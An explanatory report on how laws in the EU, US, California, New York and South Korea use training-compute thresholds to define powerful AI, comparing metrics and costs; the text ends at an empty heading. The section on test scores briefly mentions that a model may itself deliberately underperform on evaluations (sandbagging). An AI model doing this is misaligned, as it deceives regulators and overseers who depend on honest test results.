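# Defining powerful AI by floating-point operations, and the case for treating such systems as generative AI

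## What a floating-point operation is and how laws came to count them

A compute threshold is a legal line based on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, running safety tests or publishing documents. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the best-known thresholds are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The European Union uses the lower two for different purposes. The highest appeared in a US executive order in 2023 and is now in Californian law.

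Legislators chose to count floating-point operations because they wanted to single out the most powerful AI systems, and nobody had a direct way to test a system's power before it existed. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it begins.

### The unit and the speed

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of a fixed base, usually two. A computer can hold 1.5 as 3 × 2^-1 and 0.75 as 3 × 2^-2. To multiply them, it multiplies the whole numbers and adds the exponents, which gives 9 × 2^-3, or 1.125. Multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, and so is adding them. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes an enormous number of these operations.

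The US and the EU both define a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. The US definition appears in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and the EU definition appears in the European Commission's *Article 3* of the EU AI Act. An assignment merely stores a value, and engineers' estimates normally count only additions and multiplications. The US order also counts operations on whole numbers, while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point ones. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) prefer the general term "operations", since developers might one day train models with another kind of arithmetic.

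FLOP is a quantity of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten thousand to reach 10^26, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

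Executive Order 14110 used both units. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days.

Commentators often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second. ABC News' September 2024 article *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the US reporting threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A machine that fast would be a million times faster than the clusters in the order and would finish the whole training run in one second. The trade outlet PYMNTS made the same mistake in describing the EU's guidelines, as did the policy organisation Aspen Digital in criticising the EU threshold. The spelling adds to the confusion, because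 "FLOPs" can be a plural and "FLOPS" usually means a speed. In a statute, the mistake would change what the rule regulates, because a limit per second applies to whoever owns the hardware, while a limit on the total applies to a training run.

The exponents also mislead people. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 has one more zero, so a developer who has reached 10^25 FLOP has done a tenth of the computation that 10^26 requires. 10^26 is a thousand times as large as 10^23. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute behind notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. On that trend, a tenfold increase took about a year and a half.

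### How a large model comes to exist

The models that these laws target are essentially very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights. A fixed plan called the architecture determines how a computer combines these numbers with an input to produce an output. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes fragments. Training is the search for parameter values that make the outputs good.

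Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a huge body of data, mostly text for a language model, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers call this self-supervision, because the correct answers are already in the text and nobody has to label the data. Processing each token uses the model's parameters, so the number of operations rises with both the size of the model and the amount of text. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

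A newly pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the behavior that scores well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The largest share they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14%. These figures predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems, so a count of pretraining alone, which was nearly complete for the models they considered, may no longer be.

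Using a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A single reply takes very few operations compared with training, but a popular service replies to hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Compute thresholds leave that total out because they concern what went into making the model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life, so a provider that fine-tunes its own model does not create a new one.

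The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws. Researchers train models of the same general design at several sizes and measure each model's loss, or prediction error, preferably on data not used in training. Plotted against training compute, the losses fall close to a smooth curve, usually a power law in which each tenfold rise in compute cuts the avoidable part of the error by roughly the same proportion. Because adding a fixed amount of compute helps less and less as the total grows, it makes sense that legislators write thresholds as powers of ten.

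The curve holds only if data and parameters grow along with the operations, in the right ratio. It also applies only to a particular training method. A better method reaches the same loss with fewer operations, a gain that researchers call algorithmic efficiency. The curve describes prediction error. Abilities such as passing a professional exam or finding a flaw in software also tend to improve with compute, but with jumps that are hard to foresee.

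### Generative, foundation, general-purpose

A law that sets a threshold, such as 10^26 operations used in training, must also specify what kind of system it covers. Drafters have used several terms for this, which describe different features of a model.

The term "generative AI" describes a model's output. Executive Order 14110 defined it as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content such as images, video, audio or text. "Foundation model" refers more to how a model is built and what it can be used for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) reserves the term for models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by its capabilities.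 Such a model must be general enough to do many different kinds of task well, and developers must be able to build it into a variety of products.

The model behind a large chatbot fits all three descriptions, and a recital of the AI Act names large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose ones. But RTR, an Austrian regulator, cautions that general-purpose and generative AI are similar, not identical, and cases in the Commission's guidelines show the difference. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Of four models trained with 10^24 FLOP each, one learned from a broad range of internet text and is probably general-purpose. Another only transcribes speech. It meets the rule of thumb because it generates text, but the Commission would not class it as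 general-purpose because it has one narrow skill. A third writes songs from prompts and is excluded for the same reason, although almost everyone would call it generative. The fourth plays chess and is neither general-purpose nor generative in the ordinary sense. The guidelines also allow for a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP to be general-purpose if it turns out to be good at a wide range of things.

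"Frontier model" usually means a model among the most capable of its time. The Californian act defines it more narrowly, as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

All of these terms refer to models. RTR points out that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The distinction matters to a drafter because training compute is a property of the model, and one model can be part of thousands of systems.

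### What a threshold does in law

Outsiders mostly have to guess how many operations a model's training took, but its developer knows roughly, and compute thresholds impose duties based on that knowledge. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The provider can learn this before training ends, because it has to reserve chips well in advance. Providers above the threshold must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The US order required companies to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. In California, the developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model.

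The legal effect of crossing the threshold differs between laws. In the Californian act the number is part of the definition, so any foundation model above it is a frontier model. In the EU the number creates a presumption that the model is among the most advanced, which the provider may try to rebut. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as an "initial filter", an easy way for a regulator to identify which models to examine. They argue that tests of the model itself should then decide what precautions the developer has to take.

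### How the idea entered policy

Scholars and some AI companies had proposed compute thresholds before any government adopted one. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first to take effect. The AI Act got its threshold late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, the Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its uses, and the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models. The Act became law in the summer of 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

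California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a second condition, a training cost above $100 million. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz mocked the thresholds as limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute and supported the bill, conceded to ABC News that the thresholds might not capture exactly what regulators want, but said that the operation count was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

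President Trump revoked the Biden order on returning to office in January 2025, but lawmakers continued to use operation counts. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the cost condition. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change the definitions of a general-purpose model and of a floating-point operation.

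"Powerful AI" has no agreed definition, and none of these texts settled on one. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The AI Act's standard of "high-impact capabilities" is also relative, and rises as the leading models improve. Biden's order focused instead on dangerous abilities, such as escaping human control or helping a novice build a biological weapon. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, is narrower still. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it calls for classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model". These four tests could easily classify the same models differently. A threshold such as 10^25 operations is exact, but whether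 it is the right one depends on which kind of model the drafter wants to cover.

A drafter must first decide what to measure, such as operations, money spent, users reached or test scores. The drafter must then set a threshold and a procedure for changing it, and specify which operations count, from the first pretraining run to the last modification. The drafter must also decide whether to require that the systems be generative, as most products of very large training runs have been, and how to word that condition so that it treats a chess program or a protein model as intended. Even then, some models are far more or far less capable than their compute suggests, and a capable model is not always dangerous, so a drafter concerned with danger will probably need another test besides the count.

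## Choosing what to measure

A regulator cannot measure the danger of an AI model directly, so a law has to use a metric that stands in for it. Heim and Koessler place the choice of metric third among five decisions. The drafter first decides which risks the law should counter and which models could pose them. After choosing the metric, the drafter decides at what value models start to pose the risk and what requirements apply to models above that value.

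The main candidates are training compute, the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the cost of training, scores on benchmarks (standardised tests), the number of users and the developer's revenue. Ideally, the measure would track capability, be available to regulators before a model's release, be checkable by outsiders, be inexpensive to obtain and avoid burdening small developers.

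An earlier AI policy in New York shows why the question about outsiders matters. The policy left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as widespread "null compliance". Many companies did nothing, and nobody outside could tell whether they were breaking the rules or exempt from them.

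### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the most suitable measure for a first filter. They started from the scaling laws, which link more compute to lower prediction error and usually to more capability. They reasoned that a more capable model can do more harm, because people can misuse it for more dangerous things and because more people come to rely on it, so a fault such as a biased answer affects more of them.

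Training compute also has practical advantages as a measure. It is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's design or from records of hardware use. It is also hard to manipulate, because a company that uses less compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model if its training method stays the same. The company could more easily tune a model to do badly on one benchmark while keeping the underlying ability. Better training methods can also lower the count. Heim and Koessler treat this as technical progress rather than evasion, but it has much the same effect for a regulator, since a model the law was meant to cover falls below the threshold.

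Outsiders can in principle check the figure too. The companies that rent out computing power already record how much each customer uses, and they could confirm a developer's total without seeing the model's design or data. The measure also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they call optimistic. Few university groups or start-ups spend that much on one model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see who was building bigger models and roughly predict how good they would be.

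Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", because it correlates imperfectly with prediction error, as does error with capability and capability with risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of these three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The protection for small developers also weakens as computing gets cheaper. The number of operations that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that rate a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost after seven years what a run of 10^25 FLOP costs today. There is also no standard method of counting operations.

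They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele, Heim and a colleague, reports that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has already weakened, because developers get more of their gains from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The study still calls compute the best proxy available before deployment. It is also more cautious about outside checks, because it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies, about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the check is less useful where the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

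The argument is therefore that other measures follow risk more closely, but none of them is also available early, cheap to measure and hard to manipulate. Someone who does not need an early measure has much less reason to accept this argument.

### Parameters, data and money

Parameter count seems simpler to measure than training compute, since anyone with the model can count its parameters. Larger models also tend to be more capable. But mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a developer can raise the count a great deal without raising capability to match. A developer could also get below a limit by pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model with little loss of ability. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, while parameter count leaves out the data.

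The amount of data has a different weakness: it does not reflect quality. Developers can count tokens, but there is no agreed way to score how good they are, and a small, well-chosen collection can be as useful as a much larger one. Experts also disagree about whether an outsider could check the figure. Heim and Koessler rate data "medium to high" on this question, while Bommasani and colleagues warn that its size may be entirely unobservable because developers do not give outsiders access. The second view seems closer to how companies behave, since data is among the things they guard most closely.

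Training cost, which SB 1047 used alongside the operation count, tracks compute fairly well at any one time, but a given budget buys more compute as chips get cheaper. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets. A fixed cost threshold continues to exempt those developers, but the models just below it become larger and more capable every year.

Cost is also harder to measure. Discounts and more efficient use of chips can make the same run cheaper for one developer than for another, and Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost difficult to calibrate between companies. The figure also depends on which expenses are counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that counting only the final training run, without discarded attempts, would let developers leave out large parts of their work. That objection applies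 to compute as well, but to check a cost figure, an outsider would need the company's accounts in addition to its hardware records.

### Test scores come late

If the concern is what a model can do, testing its capabilities seems the obvious approach. During the negotiations on the AI Act, Google (2023) argued that any extra tier of regulation should depend on evaluations of models' outputs, "not compute, user number or training data". For example, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities is a better indicator of the danger of cyberattacks than an operation count.

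One problem with measuring capabilities is that a finished model can't be tested until training ends. The study for the Commission found that developers can be fairly sure of their total compute between a few days and a few weeks before training starts, once they have fixed the design and committed the chips. A developer that plans to train from 1 March to the end of June can therefore tell a regulator by late February that the run will take, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it can't have the finished model's score on a hacking benchmark before July. If the law requires protection against theft and the duty depends on compute, the protection can be in place on 1 March. If the duty depends on the score, the developer may leave the model poorly guarded for four months, and at the end of June a thief could steal the fully trained model.

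Two ways of assessing a model's capabilities before training ends do not work well yet. Developers can test a half-trained model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that capabilities are hardest to establish during training. Others have tried to forecast scores, but Heim and Koessler report that the forecasters disagreed too much to be relied on. A regulator can learn from the early compute figure that a large model is coming, but very little about what the model will be able to do.

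Test scores have other problems even once they are available. Small changes in the wording of a question can produce large differences in a model's answers. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the test was poorly designed. Developers can choose tests that flatter their models. A developer may also make a model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging. Experts also disagree about outside checks. Bommasani and colleagues think that an outsider can rerun a test to confirm the result, while Heim and Koessler stress that this takes expertise and access that regulators often lack.

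Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if a dangerous test result brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Losing those tests would be serious, because the public depends heavily on the large developers to learn what their models can do.

Effective compute and prediction error are intermediate between raw compute and test scores. Effective compute adjusts the operation count for better training methods. For example, a model might have four times the effective compute of an older one because matching its performance without those methods would have taken four times as many operations. Heim and Koessler rate both measures as more closely related to risk than raw compute, but developers can't measure either before training. They also advise regulators not to use effective compute until researchers agree on how to calculate it.

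### Users and developers

The number of users reflects a risk that compute does not, since a faulty model with a hundred million users can do widespread harm even if it is not especially capable. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses this measure for the internet, placing stricter duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But the figure does not exist before release, and it is a poor guide to other dangers, such as the theft of an unreleased model. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn how many people use it.

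Revenue and staff numbers describe the company, not the model. They are easy to obtain and exempt small businesses almost by definition. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using them as general tests because they fit the AI industry badly. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built very influential models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI would be covered.

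Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a company-level test that avoids part of this problem. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would exclude large companies that only experiment with AI. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise the test less often. Regulators would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, and the law could cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a failure to vet employees who might sabotage safety systems.

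They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are few enough leading developers that this would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the second, which is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less. DeepSeek is again the difficult case, since a capable developer could spend less than $1 billion.

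Heim and Koessler gave five of the seven measures rough ratings, which they call a first pass. They rated how well each measure tracks risk, which they treat as closely tied to capability, and how well it tracks development cost, which shows whether the measure spares small developers. They did not rate training cost or revenue, and the entries for those two are based on the arguments above.

| Measure | Follows risk | Available before release | Outsider can check | Easy to measure | Spares small developers |
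|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes, even before training | High | High | High |
| Parameter count | Low to medium | Yes, even before training | High | High | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Yes, even before training | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Training cost | Similar to compute, drifting over time | Yes, as an estimate | Only with the accounts | Medium | High |
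| Benchmark scores | Medium to high | Only after training | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | Sometimes | Medium | High | Medium |
| Developer's revenue | Low | Yes | Usually, from accounts | High | High |

### Compute alone, or compute with something else

The California report came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four types, based on properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model itself, or its impact on the world. Training compute belongs to the cost type, together with money and energy. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature should use headcount or revenue if it wants to shield start-ups, test results if it fears misuse,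 and how widely people use the model if it fears large-scale disruption. On this principle, compute is never the natural first choice, because no legislature is concerned about the amount of computation itself. Legislatures use it only because the measures that fit their aims better are available too late or are too hard to agree on.

The report concludes that training compute "should not be used alone", partly because text, image and other models need very different amounts of it, better algorithms would force frequent revisions to any fixed number, and the count does not reflect how people use a model after release. If legislators use compute at all, the working group thinks it may work best as an inexpensive first screen. This is close to Heim and Koessler's earlier proposal and differs mostly in emphasis. California's legislature was less cautious. SB 53, enacted three months after the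 report, defines a frontier model by its operation count, although it reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

Industry was divided on whether compute was the best available measure of a model's generality and capabilities, a question the European Commission put to companies in April 2025. The Commission's preliminary view, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported, was that compute was "an imperfect proxy" but the best metric for legal certainty at the time. One industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, calls capability evaluations the best metric but accepts compute for now. It ranks data volume and investment below compute, and points out that providers must track compute anyway to estimate their energy use. AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms, answered "No" because it doubted that compute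 alone would remain a reliable proxy.

The submission that accepts compute as a measure also asks the EU to raise its systemic-risk threshold tenfold and to offer capability tests as an optional alternative. An optional test would mostly attract developers who expect it to exempt them. But the submission is right that existing benchmarks go out of date quickly and are not standardised, so a law that relied on them entirely would leave companies unsure whether it covered them.

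Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes three camps: some favour the thresholds if regulators implement them well, some, like the researcher Sara Hooker, reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only in combination with measures closer to risk. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, leans towards the third. It praises compute as easy to define, measure and verify, but doubts that compute can be a complete solution in the longer term.

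### Filter and verdict

Much of this disagreement depends on how the law uses a measure. It can use one to decide which developers a regulator looks at, or to decide what those developers must do. Bommasani shows the difference with CyBench, a test of hacking ability. One rule might require any developer whose AI agents score highly on CyBench to install protections against cyberattacks. Another might require developers the law already covers for some other reason to run CyBench and report the score.

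Heim and Koessler argue that the more burdensome a requirement is, the more reliable the measure that triggers it should be. Crude measures should trigger only cheap and reversible requirements, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, and anything costly or lasting should wait for the test results. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. They also accept some precautions based on compute alone, such as guarding a model against theft during training, provided that the developer may relax them if the tests find little danger. On their reading, the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks should work the same way, with test results determining which precautions a provider must take.

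Suppose two developers each train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and later tests show that only one of the models can plan a serious cyberattack. A rule that sets obligations by operation count alone would hold both developers to the same safeguards permanently. A rule that uses the count to decide which models to test would require both developers to notify the regulator and run the tests, but only the developer of the model that can plan the attack would have to keep the expensive protections.

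This order also weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection about incentives. A developer that has to run tests because of its compute cannot escape the law by declining to test. It can still test carelessly or hide results, so the regulator needs some way to check its work.

It is worse for a filter to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model pays for some paperwork and a round of tests, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has to run the tests that would have revealed the danger. This is a reason to set a filter's threshold lower than one meant to decide which models are dangerous, and to give the regulator another way to reach models that fall below it.

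## Setting the number and revising it

Laws that use training compute to identify the most powerful general models set the threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and only 2 had passed 10^26. The laws also differ in who may change the threshold, which matters more each year as the largest training runs grow.

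### The thresholds so far

Besides its threshold of 10^26 operations, Executive Order 14110 had a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Under the text in the Federal Register, both numbers applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly. In its last days, the Biden administration used 10^26 again in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 relies on classified benchmarks instead of an operation count, so a developer cannot tell from the count whether the order covers its model.

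The EU threshold works as a legal presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed" to have them, so the Commission does not have to prove that it is among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

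New York now defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The revised text from the New York State Senate keeps 10^26 and drops the cost condition. It also sets a revenue test for large developers, whom the earlier version identified by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

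South Korea's parliament left the number out of its AI Basic Act, which CSET translated as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 32 imposes safety duties on systems above a threshold set by presidential decree, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with the American figure as a reference. It also requires that the system use state-of-the-art technology and have a broad impact on people's rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A system must meet all the criteria, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes, although ZwillGen mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second. Draft changes to the decree, due to take effect in July 2026, covered matters such as public procurement and which groups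 count as vulnerable, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

Some researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements with their own thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a number.

| Text | Threshold | Status | What a developer above it must do | Who can change the number |
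|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the government | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | European Commission, by delegated act |
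| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report at release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a report at release, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Legislature |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus two other criteria | In force since 22 January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send the results to the science minister | Government, by presidential decree |
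| Proposed international agreements | Bans above 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, licensing or monitoring above 10^22 to 10^25 | Proposals only | Stop, or accept licensing or monitoring | Open |

California considered a faster way to change its number. A legislative analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 quotes the argument that the Attorney General should be able to adjust the law's scope as the technology develops. The enacted version leaves that power with the legislature, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify it. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes.

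### Above the best models or below them

A legislature can set the number above the training compute of every existing model, so that the law covers only the next generation, or low enough to include the best models already on the market. The American order took the first approach, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run that Kumar and Manning list for 2023 is Google's Gemini Ultra, at about half that amount. All the notable models recorded for that year together took about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, so a single run at the threshold would equal roughly three quarters of their total.

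The EU took the second approach. In the year negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Gemini Ultra's training compute was five times the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission, think the negotiators probably chose the number to include models that matched the most advanced ones of the time.

A threshold above every existing model gives the regulator time to hire staff before the first case arrives and imposes no costs on anyone who is not planning a larger run. It also does not cover existing models, even if they turn out to be dangerous. South Korea accepted this drawback. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model yet met the country's 10^26 standard, although the government expected some to. This conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate five months earlier that two models already did. Outsiders can only estimate training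 compute, so a government may be unable to find out how many models its threshold covers until the law requires companies to report.

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticises the Korean threshold because it is ten times the EU's and will cover very few models. This is right about the first years but less convincing about later ones, because the largest training runs have been growing quickly. However, the decree's other two criteria could still keep the number of covered systems small.

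The right approach depends on what the legislature wants to learn or prevent. Erben and colleagues distinguish two aims. A regulator may want early notice of models that could have new abilities, in which case it needs to see only the largest training runs. Or it may want to cover every model that has a certain ability, in which case it has to include smaller and cheaper models as they gain it. California's legislature chose the first aim, but acknowledged in its SB 53 findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

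The biological threshold in the American order followed the second aim. A model that designs proteins can be far smaller than a chatbot, so a threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed every such model that worried the government. The order therefore set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. This approach works when a drafter can say in advance which data make a model dangerous. It is harder to apply to hacking or persuasion, which a model can learn from ordinary text and code.

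Proposed international agreements to prevent a catastrophe would ban training at thresholds that differ by a factor of 1,000. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who supported SB 1047, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues would both ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would place the ban at 10^25. Aaron Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and would monitor runs from 10^22. Since dozens of models on the market have already passed 10^25, the last two proposals would stop companies from training new models with as much compute as those they already sell.

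### What the thresholds cost to reach

The exponents are easier to judge as sums of money. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, made the conversion in 2024. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, started with Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so Clark assumed that they work at 40% of their top speed. The rest is arithmetic:

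- An H100 then performs 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour.
- A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18), or about 34.7 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $69 million.
- Multiplying by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failures gives about $104 million.

Clark estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $10.4 million, a tenth as much as a run of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's estimates of $7 million and $70 million are close to Clark's before the allowance for failures. For the older A100 chip, with different assumptions about speed and price, Clark estimated $119 million for 10^26 FLOP, also before the allowance.

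A current rental price is enough to update the figure. With the allowance, 10^26 FLOP takes about 52 million H100-hours, which cost $78 million at $1.50 an hour and $156 million at $3. Newer chips also do more work per dollar. If operations per dollar kept doubling every 2.1 years after Clark's calculation, by December 2026 a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $43 million and a run of 10^25 about $4 million. These projections follow the long-term trend, and rents can stay well above it when chips are scarce.

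The result also depends heavily on the technical assumptions. Erben and colleagues report that developers who publish their methods mostly train with 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 is half as fast, and that language-model training typically runs at 20% to 60% of a chip's top speed. With Clark's price and allowance, the cost of 10^26 FLOP then ranges from about $70 million to more than $400 million.

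SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act paired the 10^26 FLOP threshold with a $100 million cost condition. In 2024 a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million by Clark's estimate, so the two conditions covered nearly the same models. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have become the stricter one. At the projected 2026 price, $100 million pays for about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could exceed 10^26 without meeting the cost condition. Together, the conditions would have worked like a compute threshold that rose automatically as prices fell. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no such mechanism.

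The biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP exempted almost nobody. By Clark's method, a run of that size cost about $100,000 in 2024, which a university laboratory could afford.

### How many models each threshold covers

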